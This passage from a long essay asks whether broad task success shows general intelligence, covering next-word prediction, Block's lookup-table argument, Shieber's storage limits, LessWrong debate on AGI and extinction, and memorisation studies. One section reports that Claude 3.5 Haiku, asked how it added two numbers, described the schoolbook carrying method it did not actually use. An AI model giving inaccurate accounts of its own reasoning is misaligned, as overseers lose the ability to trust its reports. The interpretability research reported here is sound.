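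But few photographs show exam papers, so a system could correctly describe nearly every picture people take without knowing any chemistry. Researchers who listed vision as AI-complete may have been right about the whole domain, but they could infer little from that about what a machine would need to sort holiday photos or read number plates. The same is true of translation. A perfect translator of physics papers would need to notice when an ambiguous sentence makes physical sense on only one reading, but translating most sentences doesn't require any physics.

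### Predicting the next word

The most influential recent claim of this kind is about predicting text. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of one. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that predicting the next token well "means you understand the underlying reality that led to the ...". Text describes nearly everything people do, so a perfect predictor would have to anticipate the next line of a proof, a diagnosis or a negotiation.

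Perfect prediction might even require more ability than writing the text did. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a list on the internet in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes, such as "3,599, 59, 61". The writer of that entry only had to multiply 59 by 61, but predicting the text after "3,599" requires finding its factors, which is far harder than multiplying when the numbers are large. One critic in the comments thought parts of Yudkowsky's reasoning were confused but agreed that the difficulty of the task can exceed the human level.

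Next-word prediction seems to meet the first two conditions unusually well. We can turn a question into a prediction problem by typing it and seeing what the model predicts will come next. But a perfect predictor would give the answer people are likely to write, so it should usually give the wrong answer to a question that most people get wrong. Developers try to fix this by training models further to give good answers, but the models' success then depends on more than prediction.

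"Perfect prediction" also needs a definition, since nobody can know what follows "My favourite colour is". The best a predictor can do is give each possible word the right probability. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes a theoretical ideal, Solomonoff induction, that works for every prediction task but that no computer can carry out. Claims about perfect prediction therefore describe something no real system will do.

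Some researchers equate prediction with compression, and compression with intelligence. Good predictions save space because a word takes one bit to store if the predictor gave it a probability of 1/2, but ten bits if the probability was 1/1,024. The Hutter Prize, which rewards people for compressing a file of Wikipedia text, is based on the idea that such compression requires intelligence. *Why We Care About Understanding* objects that some compression adds no understanding. A more compact record of what the astronomer Tycho Brahe already understood, for example, would not have advanced our understanding of the heavens.

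Models have been better than people at average next-word prediction for years. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people read text from the web and guess each token before seeing it. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants were right 29% of the time on average, while OpenAI's GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a model less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every participant. Practice did not seem to help much, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

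The comparison was a little unfair to the players, who were not used to seeing words in fragments. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They also ran a second experiment, with 54 people, to estimate how well people assign probabilities to tokens, beyond picking the likeliest one. They had to estimate this indirectly, since no one can state probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. People again did worse than fairly small models.

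None of these models was generally intelligent by any ordinary standard, yet they outscored players who were. A high average score at next-word prediction is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for general intelligence.

Models outperform people at next-token prediction partly because of memory. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that they may do so by storing more general knowledge than people, and could still be poor at planning. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, give the example of a sentence about Elvis Presley's birthplace. A reader who has never learned that it was Tupelo can't predict the word, however intelligent she is. Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion words, about 150,000 times what an English-speaking child has encountered by the age of twelve. Models can also recall a name from many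 pages earlier, which helps because a name that has appeared once is likely to appear again.

According to Oh and Linzen, language models that predicted text better were also better at predicting which words slow people down, until around 2022. Since then, further improvement has made the match with human readers worse. For example, people stumble badly over "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, but models predict only mild difficulty. We can't assume that a machine that scores as well as people, or better, works the way people do.

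These findings do not refute Sutskever's claim, which is about very good prediction, not just better-than-human prediction. Suppose one word in 10,000 can be predicted only by following a long argument. A model that got all of those wrong and everything else right would score 99.99%. The words that require general intelligence may be so rare that a model could score extremely well before it had to learn to predict them.

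### Fair and unfair samples

No system masters every problem in a broad domain, so we usually want to know how much partial success should raise our confidence in its general competence. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) compares testing a system to throwing darts at a black board with a red region of unknown size. If 75 of 100 randomly thrown darts land in the red, the region probably covers more than half of the board. Likewise, if a system correctly answers 75 of 100 randomly chosen questions, it can probably answer more than half of the questions in the domain.

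The chance of being misled falls quickly as the sample grows. If the system can answer no more than half of the questions, the probability that it gets more than 75% of *k* random ones right is below e^(−*k*/16). That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. In defending the Turing test, Shieber argued that an interrogator's questions can establish a general capacity for sensible conversation in much the same way.

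His threshold of one half is too low for some purposes, as the ten-type tasks show. Even a perfect score on 100 random problem types does not firmly rule out a 3% failure rate, because a system that fails on 3% of types still has about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right. Such a system would fail about a quarter of the tasks that need ten types.

The bigger difficulty is that the test problems have to be chosen at random. Nobody has a list of all mathematical problems or all conversations to sample from, and the problems people use differ from the rest in ways that matter. They tend to be short and easy to mark, and developers may have trained the system on similar ones. Companies also prefer to publish successes, which is why Andrew Sutherland wanted to see the problems OpenAI's model had failed to solve.

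A large sample of problems can also provide little evidence if the same idea solves many of them. A solver that can tell odd totals from even ones could solve a thousand pigeonhole formulas, each with a different number of pigeons, by the same argument, and we would learn little more from the thousand than from the first. Solving a hundred olympiad problems that each need a different idea would be better evidence of competence in mathematics than solving a thousand that need only five ideas between them.

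Finally, a representative sample of the domain may not represent the tasks. In the toy example, a random sample of the 1,000 types would correctly show that the system solves about half of them, even if all 200 tasks translated into types it can't solve. If we care about the tasks, we should sample the problems they translate into. This can work in a system's favour. An engineer who wants to know whether a SAT solver will be able to check next year's chip can learn a lot from how it did on last year's, regardless of how it does on pigeonhole problems.

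## Lookup tables and the definition of intelligence

TsviBT accepted that doing everything in a general domain shows general capability, provided we can rule out something like a lookup table. Nobody could build a table that covered a domain as large as conversation, but the exception comes from an old argument about whether we can define intelligence by what a machine does, regardless of how it does it.

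Shieber traces the argument to a passing remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy in 1956. They noted that a designer could in principle give a machine a complete "dictionary" of prepared responses to everything anyone might type. The machine would satisfy Turing's test, but it "does not reflect our usual intuitive concept of thinking". Most people know the argument from the philosopher Ned Block, who worked it out in detail 25 years later.

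### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block set out to refute the view that intelligence is just a capacity to behave in certain ways. He first strengthened the view so that his objection would not depend on faults its defenders could easily fix.

Turing's test relies on a human judge, who may reject an intelligent machine because of its machine-like style or may be too easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk in private to ELIZA, the chat program he had written. Block therefore removed the judge and supposed, for the sake of argument, that we could state exactly which replies are "sensible". He also replaced behaviour with capacity, because a paralysed person, or one who has decided to play dumb, can be intelligent without saying anything sensible. On the revised definition, a system has conversational intelligence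 if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, so it can't qualify just because the questions it was asked happened to be easy.

This definition avoids the usual objections to defining mental states by behaviour. A good enough actor can show every sign of pain without feeling any, so pain can't be the same thing as pain behaviour. It is harder to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent, but Block designed an imaginary machine that behaves intelligently without being so.

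Two people typing to each other for an hour could produce only a finite number of sequences of sentences, because a keyboard has a limited number of keys and people can type only so fast. Block imagines a large team of programmers who go through all these sequences and record on tape the ones in which the second person's remarks are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, the programmers would probably have to imitate a particular person, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.

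Suppose the interrogator types "Do you like gardening?" The machine searches the tape for conversations that begin with this sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence as its reply. The interrogator answers. The machine then searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up. In a more compact version, the programmers store a branching tree with one reply to each possible opening, one reply to each possible answer to that, and so on. The machine only has to keep its place in the tree. It can still refer back to earlier remarks, because the programmers wrote each branch for one conversation.

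The machine can reply sensibly to anything, so it is intelligent by the definition, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of for that conversation. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who might seem like a genius to anyone who saw only one of the boards.

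Block considered the objection that this would count against every intelligent machine, since people design them all. He replied that designers could give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems. Its answers would then be its own, just as a child's are, however much her parents did to bring her up. His verdict also doesn't depend on who wrote the table, since he says in a footnote that one created by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary.

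Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one of them was intelligent.

Block thought a machine could be intelligent without thinking the way people do. Suppose Martians trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, and psychologists then discover that their minds work quite differently from ours. Block thought it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they were not intelligent after all. His argument excludes only one kind of processing. He thought that intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps connected with applying general principles, and he admitted that he could not say much more about it. He did not think he had to, because we can reject a definition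 of life that implies paper clips are alive without having a better one.

That is a fair defence of the refutation. But people often want to apply the argument to real machines, and to do that they would need to know how much richness is enough.

### A table too big to build

Block considered the objection that the table is impossibly large. He started from an estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences and assumed, arbitrarily by his own account, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The tree is smaller because it branches only where the interrogator speaks, but with 50 sentences from the interrogator it would still have about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

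Block's main reply was that the machine only has to be logically possible. Suppose gold is the only yellow metal that has ever reached a village. The villagers can safely identify gold by its colour, but they would be wrong to define gold as yellow metal. A visitor could show them this by describing brass, even if she had none with her. Block was also objecting to a definition, so his counterexample could be a machine that nobody will ever build.

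Block did not quite concede that the machine was physically impossible. He thought the physics of the time did not rule out infinitely divisible matter, in which case the whole table might fit inside a head. He also pointed out that people do badly in long tests, where they misread questions, get bored and complain. A machine that had to do only as well as most people could combine a fairly small tree with some tricks like ELIZA's. Block accepted that such tricks could only delay the explosion in size, since the point of the machine is "to substitute memory for intelligence".

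Removing the fixed time limit does not help the definition much. A finite table must eventually fail, but so would any human, since no one lives long enough to pass a 500-year test.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested also requiring an intelligent system to avoid an exponential explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the resources it needs. Block answered that this condition is about how the system works, so anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism. He also thought the condition was ambiguous. If postponing the explosion for long enough counts as avoiding it, a cleverly shortened table might qualify. If not, people might fail, since our own minds may only postpone it.

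Block then described a machine that would satisfy even the amended definition. It predicts what you would say by calculating the movements of all the particles in your body, and it could do this for a year with the same equipment it needs for an hour. He thought it arguably unintelligent as well, and said the same of machines that simulate a person's neurons or psychology. These judgments are much less convincing than his verdict on the lookup table, because such machines do a lot of processing, and some of it has the same structure as the person's own. Shieber reports that by 2002 Block thought the claim went too far.

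### How long a table could last

Shieber granted that the lookup table is conceivable and asked whether a Turing test could rule it out in practice. He proposed that a system is intelligent if it can converse sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. We can't inspect a machine's storage through a typed conversation, but we know the machine fits inside the universe. In 2007 he estimated that a conversation of less than a minute would exhaust any table small enough to fit there.

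Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, refined the estimate. English carries only about one bit of information per character (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice), because readers can guess much of what comes next. At five characters a word and 200 words a minute, a conversation carries 5 × 200 / 60, or about 16.7, bits a second. The table must cover about 2^(16.7*t*) possible conversations after *t* seconds, which is about 100,000 after one second and ten billion after two.

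Suppose the table needs only one bit of storage for each conversation, which is far too generous. A store of *N* bits then runs out when 2^(16.7*t*) equals *N*, so the longest test it can survive is

*t* = log₂(*N*) / 16.7 seconds.

Shieber imagined the largest possible store as a sphere about 14 billion light-years across that holds one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres on a side. It could hold roughly 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 610, and dividing it by 16.7 gives about 37 seconds.

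Most of that store would be useless, because no signal travels faster than light. In a test of 37 seconds, only the part within 37 light-seconds could affect a reply. A store of that size lasts about 27 seconds, which means that only the part within 27 light-seconds matters, and repeating the calculation barely changes the answer. Shieber also worked out the limits for smaller stores:

| Store | Density | Longest test |
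|---|---|---|
| Whole universe, ignoring signal time | One bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| Everything close enough to send a signal in time | One bit per Planck volume | 27.1 seconds |
| Sphere the size of the Earth | One bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
| Sphere one mile in radius | One bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
| Sphere one mile in radius | One terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

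The limits differ so little because doubling the storage adds only one bit to the logarithm, or 0.06 seconds to the test. For the same reason, leaving conversations out hardly helps. A table that covered only one possible conversation in a million would last 1.2 seconds longer. That largely answers Block's point that the table need not be perfect, as long as the machine uses no tricks.

Shieber also answered the suggestion about infinitely divisible matter. Under the holographic principle, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter divides. On that basis the limit is about 18 seconds. Even if his original estimate of the universe's storage were too low by 1,000 orders of magnitude, a test of about 800 words would still be enough.

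The calculation assumes nonstop talking at normal speed. In an actual Turing test people type, which is slower, and only the interrogator's words create new branches in Block's tree. It is therefore safer to state the limits in interrogator's words: about 122 for the universe-sized store and about 19 for the last store listed in the table. Some interrogators in Jones and Bergen's short games may well have typed fewer than 122 words, so those games did not strictly rule out a lookup table the size of the universe, but they did rule out most lookup tables that anybody could conceivably build. Shieber's blog post *…“blockhead” argument…* (2015) puts the limit at "no more than a few seconds", which is true of the terabit store but not of the larger ones.

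So if a machine can talk sensibly for an hour about whatever the interrogator likes, we can be sure without opening it that it is not a pure lookup table. Savova and Peshkin likewise argue in *Is the Turing Test Good Enough?* that nobody could construct Block's table and that a suitable test would expose any machine that relied on one. TsviBT's exception therefore makes no practical difference when a system has mastered a domain as large as conversation.

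Lookup tables can matter in smaller domains. At five bits a word, there are only about 2²⁵, or 33 million, typical five-word questions, and a table of answers to all of them would fit on a phone. An exam of short, separate questions is therefore much weaker evidence against memorisation than a conversation in which each question depends on the last answer.

Shieber concluded in 2014 that the memorising machine is not a valid objection to treating the Turing test as a sufficient condition for intelligence, because the tests it could pass are too short to count as Turing tests. This is right if we use the test as evidence of intelligence, but it does not defend the definition of intelligence that Block attacked. A test can be reliable without defining what it detects, just as villagers could identify gold by its colour without ever being misled, even though gold is not the same thing as yellow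 metal.

Turing may not have needed a definition of thinking. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) quotes the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who see no evidence that he was offering one. In their view, he claimed only that any machine that does well at his imitation game in the actual world thinks. McDermott agrees that Turing did not mean to define thinking, but does not see why possible worlds should matter. He prefers to question whether the lookup table is unintelligent.

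### A table made from a mind

Drew McDermott, who had warned his colleagues about wishful mnemonics in 1976, thought people had accepted the argument too quickly. Almost everyone who hears about the table agrees that it would be stupid, without asking how intelligent it would be if it existed.

McDermott proposed three ground rules. The table must cover every conversation, with no vague appeal to tricks. Nobody may produce it by acting out all the replies. Both sides must leave open the possibility that scientists will one day write a program that models the human mind, or at least everything about it except conscious experience.

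Suppose they do, and the program models Aunt Bertha. Programmers often make software faster by replacing a calculation with stored results. For example, a game that needs the sine of an angle thousands of times a second can look it up in a table. Other software can make such changes automatically, and in principle it could replace the whole model with a table of what the model would say at every point in every possible hour-long conversation. McDermott argued that if we say the original program has thoughts, we should say the same of this optimised version. It would have "the same intelligence, just a shorter lifespan", since it stops working after an hour. He claimed only that Block could not assume the table doesn't think, not that it definitely does.

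He noted that Aunt Bertha would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so the table has to store when to type each character as well as the words. The judges also must not compare notes, or they might notice that the same table produced all the conversations.

McDermott thought that people pictured the machine's little search program, which is obviously stupid, and overlooked the table. Someone who watched a single brain cell would not see anything clever either.

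His case is more vivid if we imagine the software working in stages. First it replaces Aunt Bertha's mental arithmetic with a lookup table, and nobody would say this ends her intelligence. Then it replaces her knowledge of train times, her stock of jokes, and so on. It is hard to say at which stage she would stop thinking, but she could still stop, just as a man who loses his hair one strand at a time ends up bald even though no single strand makes the difference.

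Block could reply that the table's origin does not matter, as he had already said. If a table that arose by accident is unintelligent because its processing is so simple, so is one that arose by optimisation. On his view, the software has preserved Aunt Bertha's behaviour but removed her intelligence. McDermott can't answer that the behaviour is unchanged, because the two disagree about whether behaviour is enough for intelligence.

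Any thinking behind the table's replies may also have happened before the test. To fill in the table, the software has to determine what Aunt Bertha would say in each of perhaps 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations. If the only way to do that is to run the model, she has already thought about every reply once. The table would then be a recording of her thoughts, and looking up a reply during the test would involve no new thinking.

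The table also lacks some of the model's structure. If the judge mentions in the third minute that his dog is called Max, the model can store the name once and use it in any later reply. In the tree, the name has to appear separately in a huge number of branches, and nothing connects the copies. Perhaps this is part of what Block meant by richness.

These are reasons to side with Block, but McDermott only needed to create doubt. Block bases his verdict on an impression of a machine too large for anyone to picture, and such impressions are not very reliable.

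### How definitions deal with the table

As McDermott notes, Shannon and McCarthy thought in 1956 that a definition of thinking should involve "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses". Later definitions differ in whether they include such a condition.

In the late 1990s the computer scientist David Dowe and the philosopher Alan Hájek proposed adding a requirement to the Turing test. As McDermott describes it, the program must be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress its information about the world. The multiplication method children learn at school is an example of compression. It fits on one page and can replace a table of all products up to a million times a million, which has 10¹² entries. It also works for larger numbers.

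Dowe and Hájek's requirement excludes Block's table, but it has to be stated carefully. The table that McDermott imagined has a short description: "run this model of Aunt Bertha on every possible conversation and store the replies." By the usual mathematical measure of information, the length of the shortest description, the table contains little more than the model does. To exclude it, Dowe and Hájek have to count the storage that the machine actually uses. They also have to say what size is reasonable, which is difficult without knowing how large an intelligent machine has to be. And because storage is a fact about the inside of the machine, they accept Block's main conclusion by imposing this requirement, as Dennett did with his.

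Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter went the other way. Their 2007 definition of universal intelligence is entirely about what an agent achieves:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), added up over every computable environment μ.

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent with a high score does well in a wide range of environments, and the simple ones carry the most weight.

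The formula contains no limit on time or memory. It defines an agent, π, as a complete list of what to do after every possible history of observations and rewards. A lookup table and a thinking person who would always do the same things are therefore the same π and get the same score.

A real table would have to end somewhere, but this would lower its score very little. The total reward in any environment is at most 1, so rewards that come very late can't add much. If the agent can perceive only a finite number of different things at each step, a long enough table can score as close as we like to the agent it copies.

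Legg and Hutter's measure therefore fits general competence better than it fits Block's idea of intelligence. Competence may be all we want to know about a machine if we only care what it will achieve. The measure is also hard to use as a practical test, because no program can calculate K(μ) for every environment.

François Chollet's definition, based on efficiency at acquiring skills, makes a system's history count, unlike Legg and Hutter's. Besides prior knowledge and experience, it takes account of how different the new tasks are from anything the system or its developers had prepared for. In a simplified form, the credit for a skill is

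skill × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience).

If two students get the same mark in Spanish after the same number of lessons, and one of them already spoke Portuguese, the other has shown more intelligence by this standard.

Block's table would score zero because its prior knowledge includes a reply for every possible conversation, which leaves it nothing to generalise to. If the interrogator spent half an hour explaining a card game she had just invented and then played it against the machine, the machine would play sensibly. This would look to her exactly like learning, but the machine could do it only because its programmers had foreseen this game, along with every other game that somebody could explain in half an hour.

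She could not discover the difference from the conversation alone, so Chollet's definition also supports Block's argument. To apply the definition, we need to know what the system started with and what its developers expected. This is a serious difficulty in practice, because a developer who has trained a model on much of the internet may not know whether the training data included a similar problem. Partly for this reason, Chollet designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles, to need as little prior knowledge as possible.

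Chollet's main formula limits information but not computation, so a program that learned each new game from three examples by testing billions of possible rules could score very well. Someone who shares Dennett's worry about combinatorial explosion might want to limit computation too.

### Ruthenis and niplav

A version of the table reappeared in September 2025, in the LessWrong discussion where TsviBT criticised the argument from mathematics. Thane Ruthenis thought that large language models might conceivably become capable of killing everyone and still not be AGI. He asked readers to imagine an infinitely large flowchart that pairs every possible sequence of observations with the actions a general intelligence would take. The flowchart would be an AGI for all practical purposes if we had an impossible computer that could run it, but it would not have an AGI's structure.

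Ruthenis then considered a finite flowchart. Even an enormous one can only approximate a general intelligence, and he expected the approximation to get worse quickly as the flowchart shrank. His real example was Cyc, a project that paid experts to write down common sense as logical statements and accumulated about 30 million of them at a cost of $200 million. Ruthenis thought a version the size of Jupiter could probably defeat humanity, but the version people could afford seemed doomed. He saw the same pattern in AI companies that pay experts to write examples for their models to learn from, although he granted that automatic training is far more efficient than writing rules by hand.

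A participant called niplav found it strange to define AGI by its internals rather than its capabilities, and would have suspected Ruthenis of moving the goalposts if not for the context. The questions that mattered to niplav were whether AI systems would drive humanity extinct and whether those systems would then survive. A third commenter guessed that over 90% of AI researchers would call any model capable of driving humanity extinct an AGI.

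Ruthenis replied by comparing a mathematical function with its Taylor polynomial, a simpler formula that matches the function closely near one point. For example, *x* − *x*³/6 approximates the sine of *x*. At *x* = 0.5 the formula gives 0.4792 and the true value is 0.4794. At *x* = 3 it gives −1.5 and the true value is 0.14. Someone who had checked only small values might think the two were the same, but knowing which formula was in use would let them predict where it would fail.

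He expected approximations of general intelligence to fail in similar ways. They might need much more computing power, or be brilliant at some problems and worse than a toddler at others. They might be unable to open up new fields without human guidance, or be able to plan coherently for a thousand years but not for a hundred thousand. He admitted that these limitations might make no difference to whether they could kill us.

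In reply, niplav offered a sufficient condition for AGI: any software that can cause human extinction even if people try to prevent it. One commenter objected that a program that steers a rocket to push an asteroid into the Earth might meet this condition, and Ruthenis had already observed that a big enough antimatter bomb is not an AGI. But these examples count only against niplav's condition. Someone who cares only about capabilities can still exclude the asteroid program because it can do just one thing.

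The better argument on niplav's side is that there may be no single structure to approximate. In niplav's view, many different algorithms can think, and "generality" is a loose name for some of their many differences taken together. Ruthenis had written that humans use a "correct" algorithm for general intelligence. Block's argument does not support that claim, because Block excluded only one kind of processing and thought that his Martians could be intelligent with a very different kind from ours. Ruthenis needs the further claim that all general intelligences have something important in common, and the flowchart does not show that they do.

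One could add that every failure on Ruthenis's list is a failure to do something, so a long and varied enough test of capabilities would reveal it, and a definition in terms of capabilities can include it. But nobody can wait a hundred thousand years to see whether a machine fails. Ruthenis's best reply is that we have to predict how systems will behave outside the conditions we have tested, and that our ideas about their structure affect those predictions. An engineer similarly studies a bridge's design before allowing heavier lorries onto it. Someone who defines AGI by capabilities can accept this and treat structure as evidence of what a system will be able to do.

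Another commenter thought both of them had overlooked a way an approximation can improve. People make mistakes in arithmetic, but they can check their work or build a calculator, and so get as close to perfect as they like. An imperfect general intelligence might likewise build or turn into a better one. On this view, we should ask whether a system can correct its own faults, which a fixed table can't do.

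Ruthenis made one prediction that people can check soon. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expected the length of the tasks that models can complete, as METR measures it, to grow faster and faster. Ruthenis thought this quite likely if models were acquiring the same general skills as people. If the models were only approximations limited to certain domains, growth might continue at the existing rate as long as companies kept increasing computing power and data in the same way.

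METR's figures have not settled the matter. In January 2026, METR estimated that the length of these tasks had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. That looks like the acceleration Kokotajlo expected, although some of it had happened before Ruthenis wrote. It might also simply reflect faster growth in what companies put into training. By May, the best models had reached the limit of what METR could measure reliably.

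## How far current models resemble lookup tables

Ruthenis compared language models with Cyc to argue that a system can gain ability by accumulating expert knowledge one field at a time, without ever acquiring a general method for dealing with something new. This criticism is more realistic than the claim that language models are literally flowcharts, which he did not believe.

When Cyc ran out of time on a problem, the staff would call an expert, ask how she would have solved it, and enter her rules of thumb as new statements. They put in some 2,000 person-years, hoping that Cyc would come to contain enough knowledge to read ordinary text and learn without their help. To support his comparison with Cyc, Ruthenis quoted a writer who said AI companies were spending billions of dollars on expert-written examples. The companies were also building near-perfect copies of websites such as Airbnb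 for models to practise on. If models improve in this way, a high score in oncology may show only that a company paid oncologists to write examples for the model.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng gives a similar account of the work in his letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. To improve a model's knowledge of a niche area of finance, for example, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of text about it, remove duplicates and poor passages, and paraphrase the rest. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may have to build many simulated environments in which it practises a narrow set of tasks. Ng thinks models are more general than earlier programs but far less general than people, who can do a wider range of tasks after much less reading and practice. Unlike Ruthenis, he expects piecemeal work and models' existing, limited ability to generalise to keep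 producing rapid progress.

Teaching a model one field at a time does not necessarily make it a lookup table. Medical students also learn from worked cases, one speciality at a time, and can then treat patients whose cases appear in no textbook. To find out whether models are more like the students or the table, we have to test them on new problems of a familiar kind.

### How much a model can store

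*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information a model can store in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model that completes a sum correctly may have stored the answer or may be able to add, so the researchers trained small models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. A model could predict these strings better than chance only if it had stored information about them.

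Morris and colleagues trained models on strings of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so a string contains 64 × 11, or 704 bits. If a trained model's predictions allow a string to be recorded in 100 bits, the model has stored the other 604. The researchers added up the stored bits across all the strings, and used more and more strings until the total stopped rising. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it stopped at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. Across all the models, they estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

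That estimate comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, and it is a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings. With other set-ups, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Allen-Zhu and Li, found about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter in a test with random labels.

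We can combine these figures with Shieber's formula for how long a lookup table could keep up a conversation. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would hold 3.6 trillion bits. An exhaustive table of that size would last

log₂(3.6 × 10¹²) / 16.7 ≈ 41.7 / 16.7 ≈ 2.5 seconds,

or about eight words. This is arithmetic, not a measurement of any real model, but the answer barely depends on the uncertain part. At 0.8 bits per parameter the table would last 2.4 seconds. Since models can converse sensibly for much longer than that, they are not exhaustive tables.

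Current models could still have memorised a great deal. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. Even at 2 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model could store more than 100 times as much. That is ample room for the answers to old exam questions, but we can't tell from a model's capacity what it has stored.

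However, models cannot have stored most of their training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store only about 0.002 bits per token, while an English word carries about five bits of information. When they trained models on real text, the models memorised particular passages until they were full, then began to learn patterns that many passages share. One theory is that full models have to learn shared patterns because these take up less space.

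Morris and colleagues also gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they could continue it word for word. Models trained on very little text could do so for every training passage. As the amount of training text grew, the success rate fell until it almost equalled the rate for passages outside the training data. An exact quotation may therefore be the result of good prediction rather than memorization. But the researchers had carefully removed duplicates from their text, and a model trained on thousands of copies of a famous passage is more likely to have memorized it.

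### How one model adds

Researchers can also look inside a model while it answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using "features", units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. They traced which features led to an answer, then suppressed or swapped those features in the original model to see whether the answer changed as expected.

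"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. On one, a feature works like an entry in a lookup table, mapping a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 to a number ending in 5. The other path estimates the size of the answer, from "something near 36 plus something near 60" to "about 92". The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so this method works whenever the estimate is off by less than five.

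A pure lookup table for adding two numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000 entries, one for each pair, while a table of last digits needs only 100. Children learn the same 100 facts at school, then carry the 1 from a sum such as 6 + 9 = 15 into the tens column. Claude uses a rough estimate of the total instead of carrying. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of whether it retrieves answers or works them out.

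The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contained no sums. One was a list of academic references that cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960. The feature helped the model predict the year of publication, 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The training data is unlikely to have included a 1998 date for volume 36, so the model must have been calculating the year.

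Retrieval and calculation can also contribute to the same answer. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first identified Texas, then its capital. When the researchers swapped the model's Texas features for California ones, it answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut that led to "Austin" without first identifying Texas.

The model has learned something reusable, even if it is not the method we teach. A supporter of Ruthenis could reply that small tables and rough estimates are just the sort of patchwork he described, but the same rule works in sums, references and astronomical records, whereas Cyc's rules of thumb often applied to only one field.

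This evidence shows that such mechanisms exist in one model, but it doesn't show how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues say their methods give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from those. The second network also imitates the original imperfectly. And adding two small numbers in one step is very different from writing a long proof, in which a model can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again.

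### Altered problems

A simpler test is to alter a problem and see whether the model can still solve it. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes an early example, GSM-Symbolic, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues turned problems into templates with changeable numbers and wording. A question about 12 apples might become one about 17 pears. A model that had stored only the original answer, and not the method, would get the new question wrong.

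*MATH-Perturb* (2025) also tries to detect stored methods. According to *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), it took problems from the hardest level of a standard collection and altered each in two ways. The simple alteration leaves the original method intact, while the hard one makes it useless. Suppose the problem is to add the numbers from 1 to 100. Pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on gives 50 pairs that each total 101. This method still works if we change 100 to 200, but it fails if we add the squares of the numbers instead, because the pairs no longer have equal totals (1² + 100² is 10,001, but 2² + 99² is 9,805).

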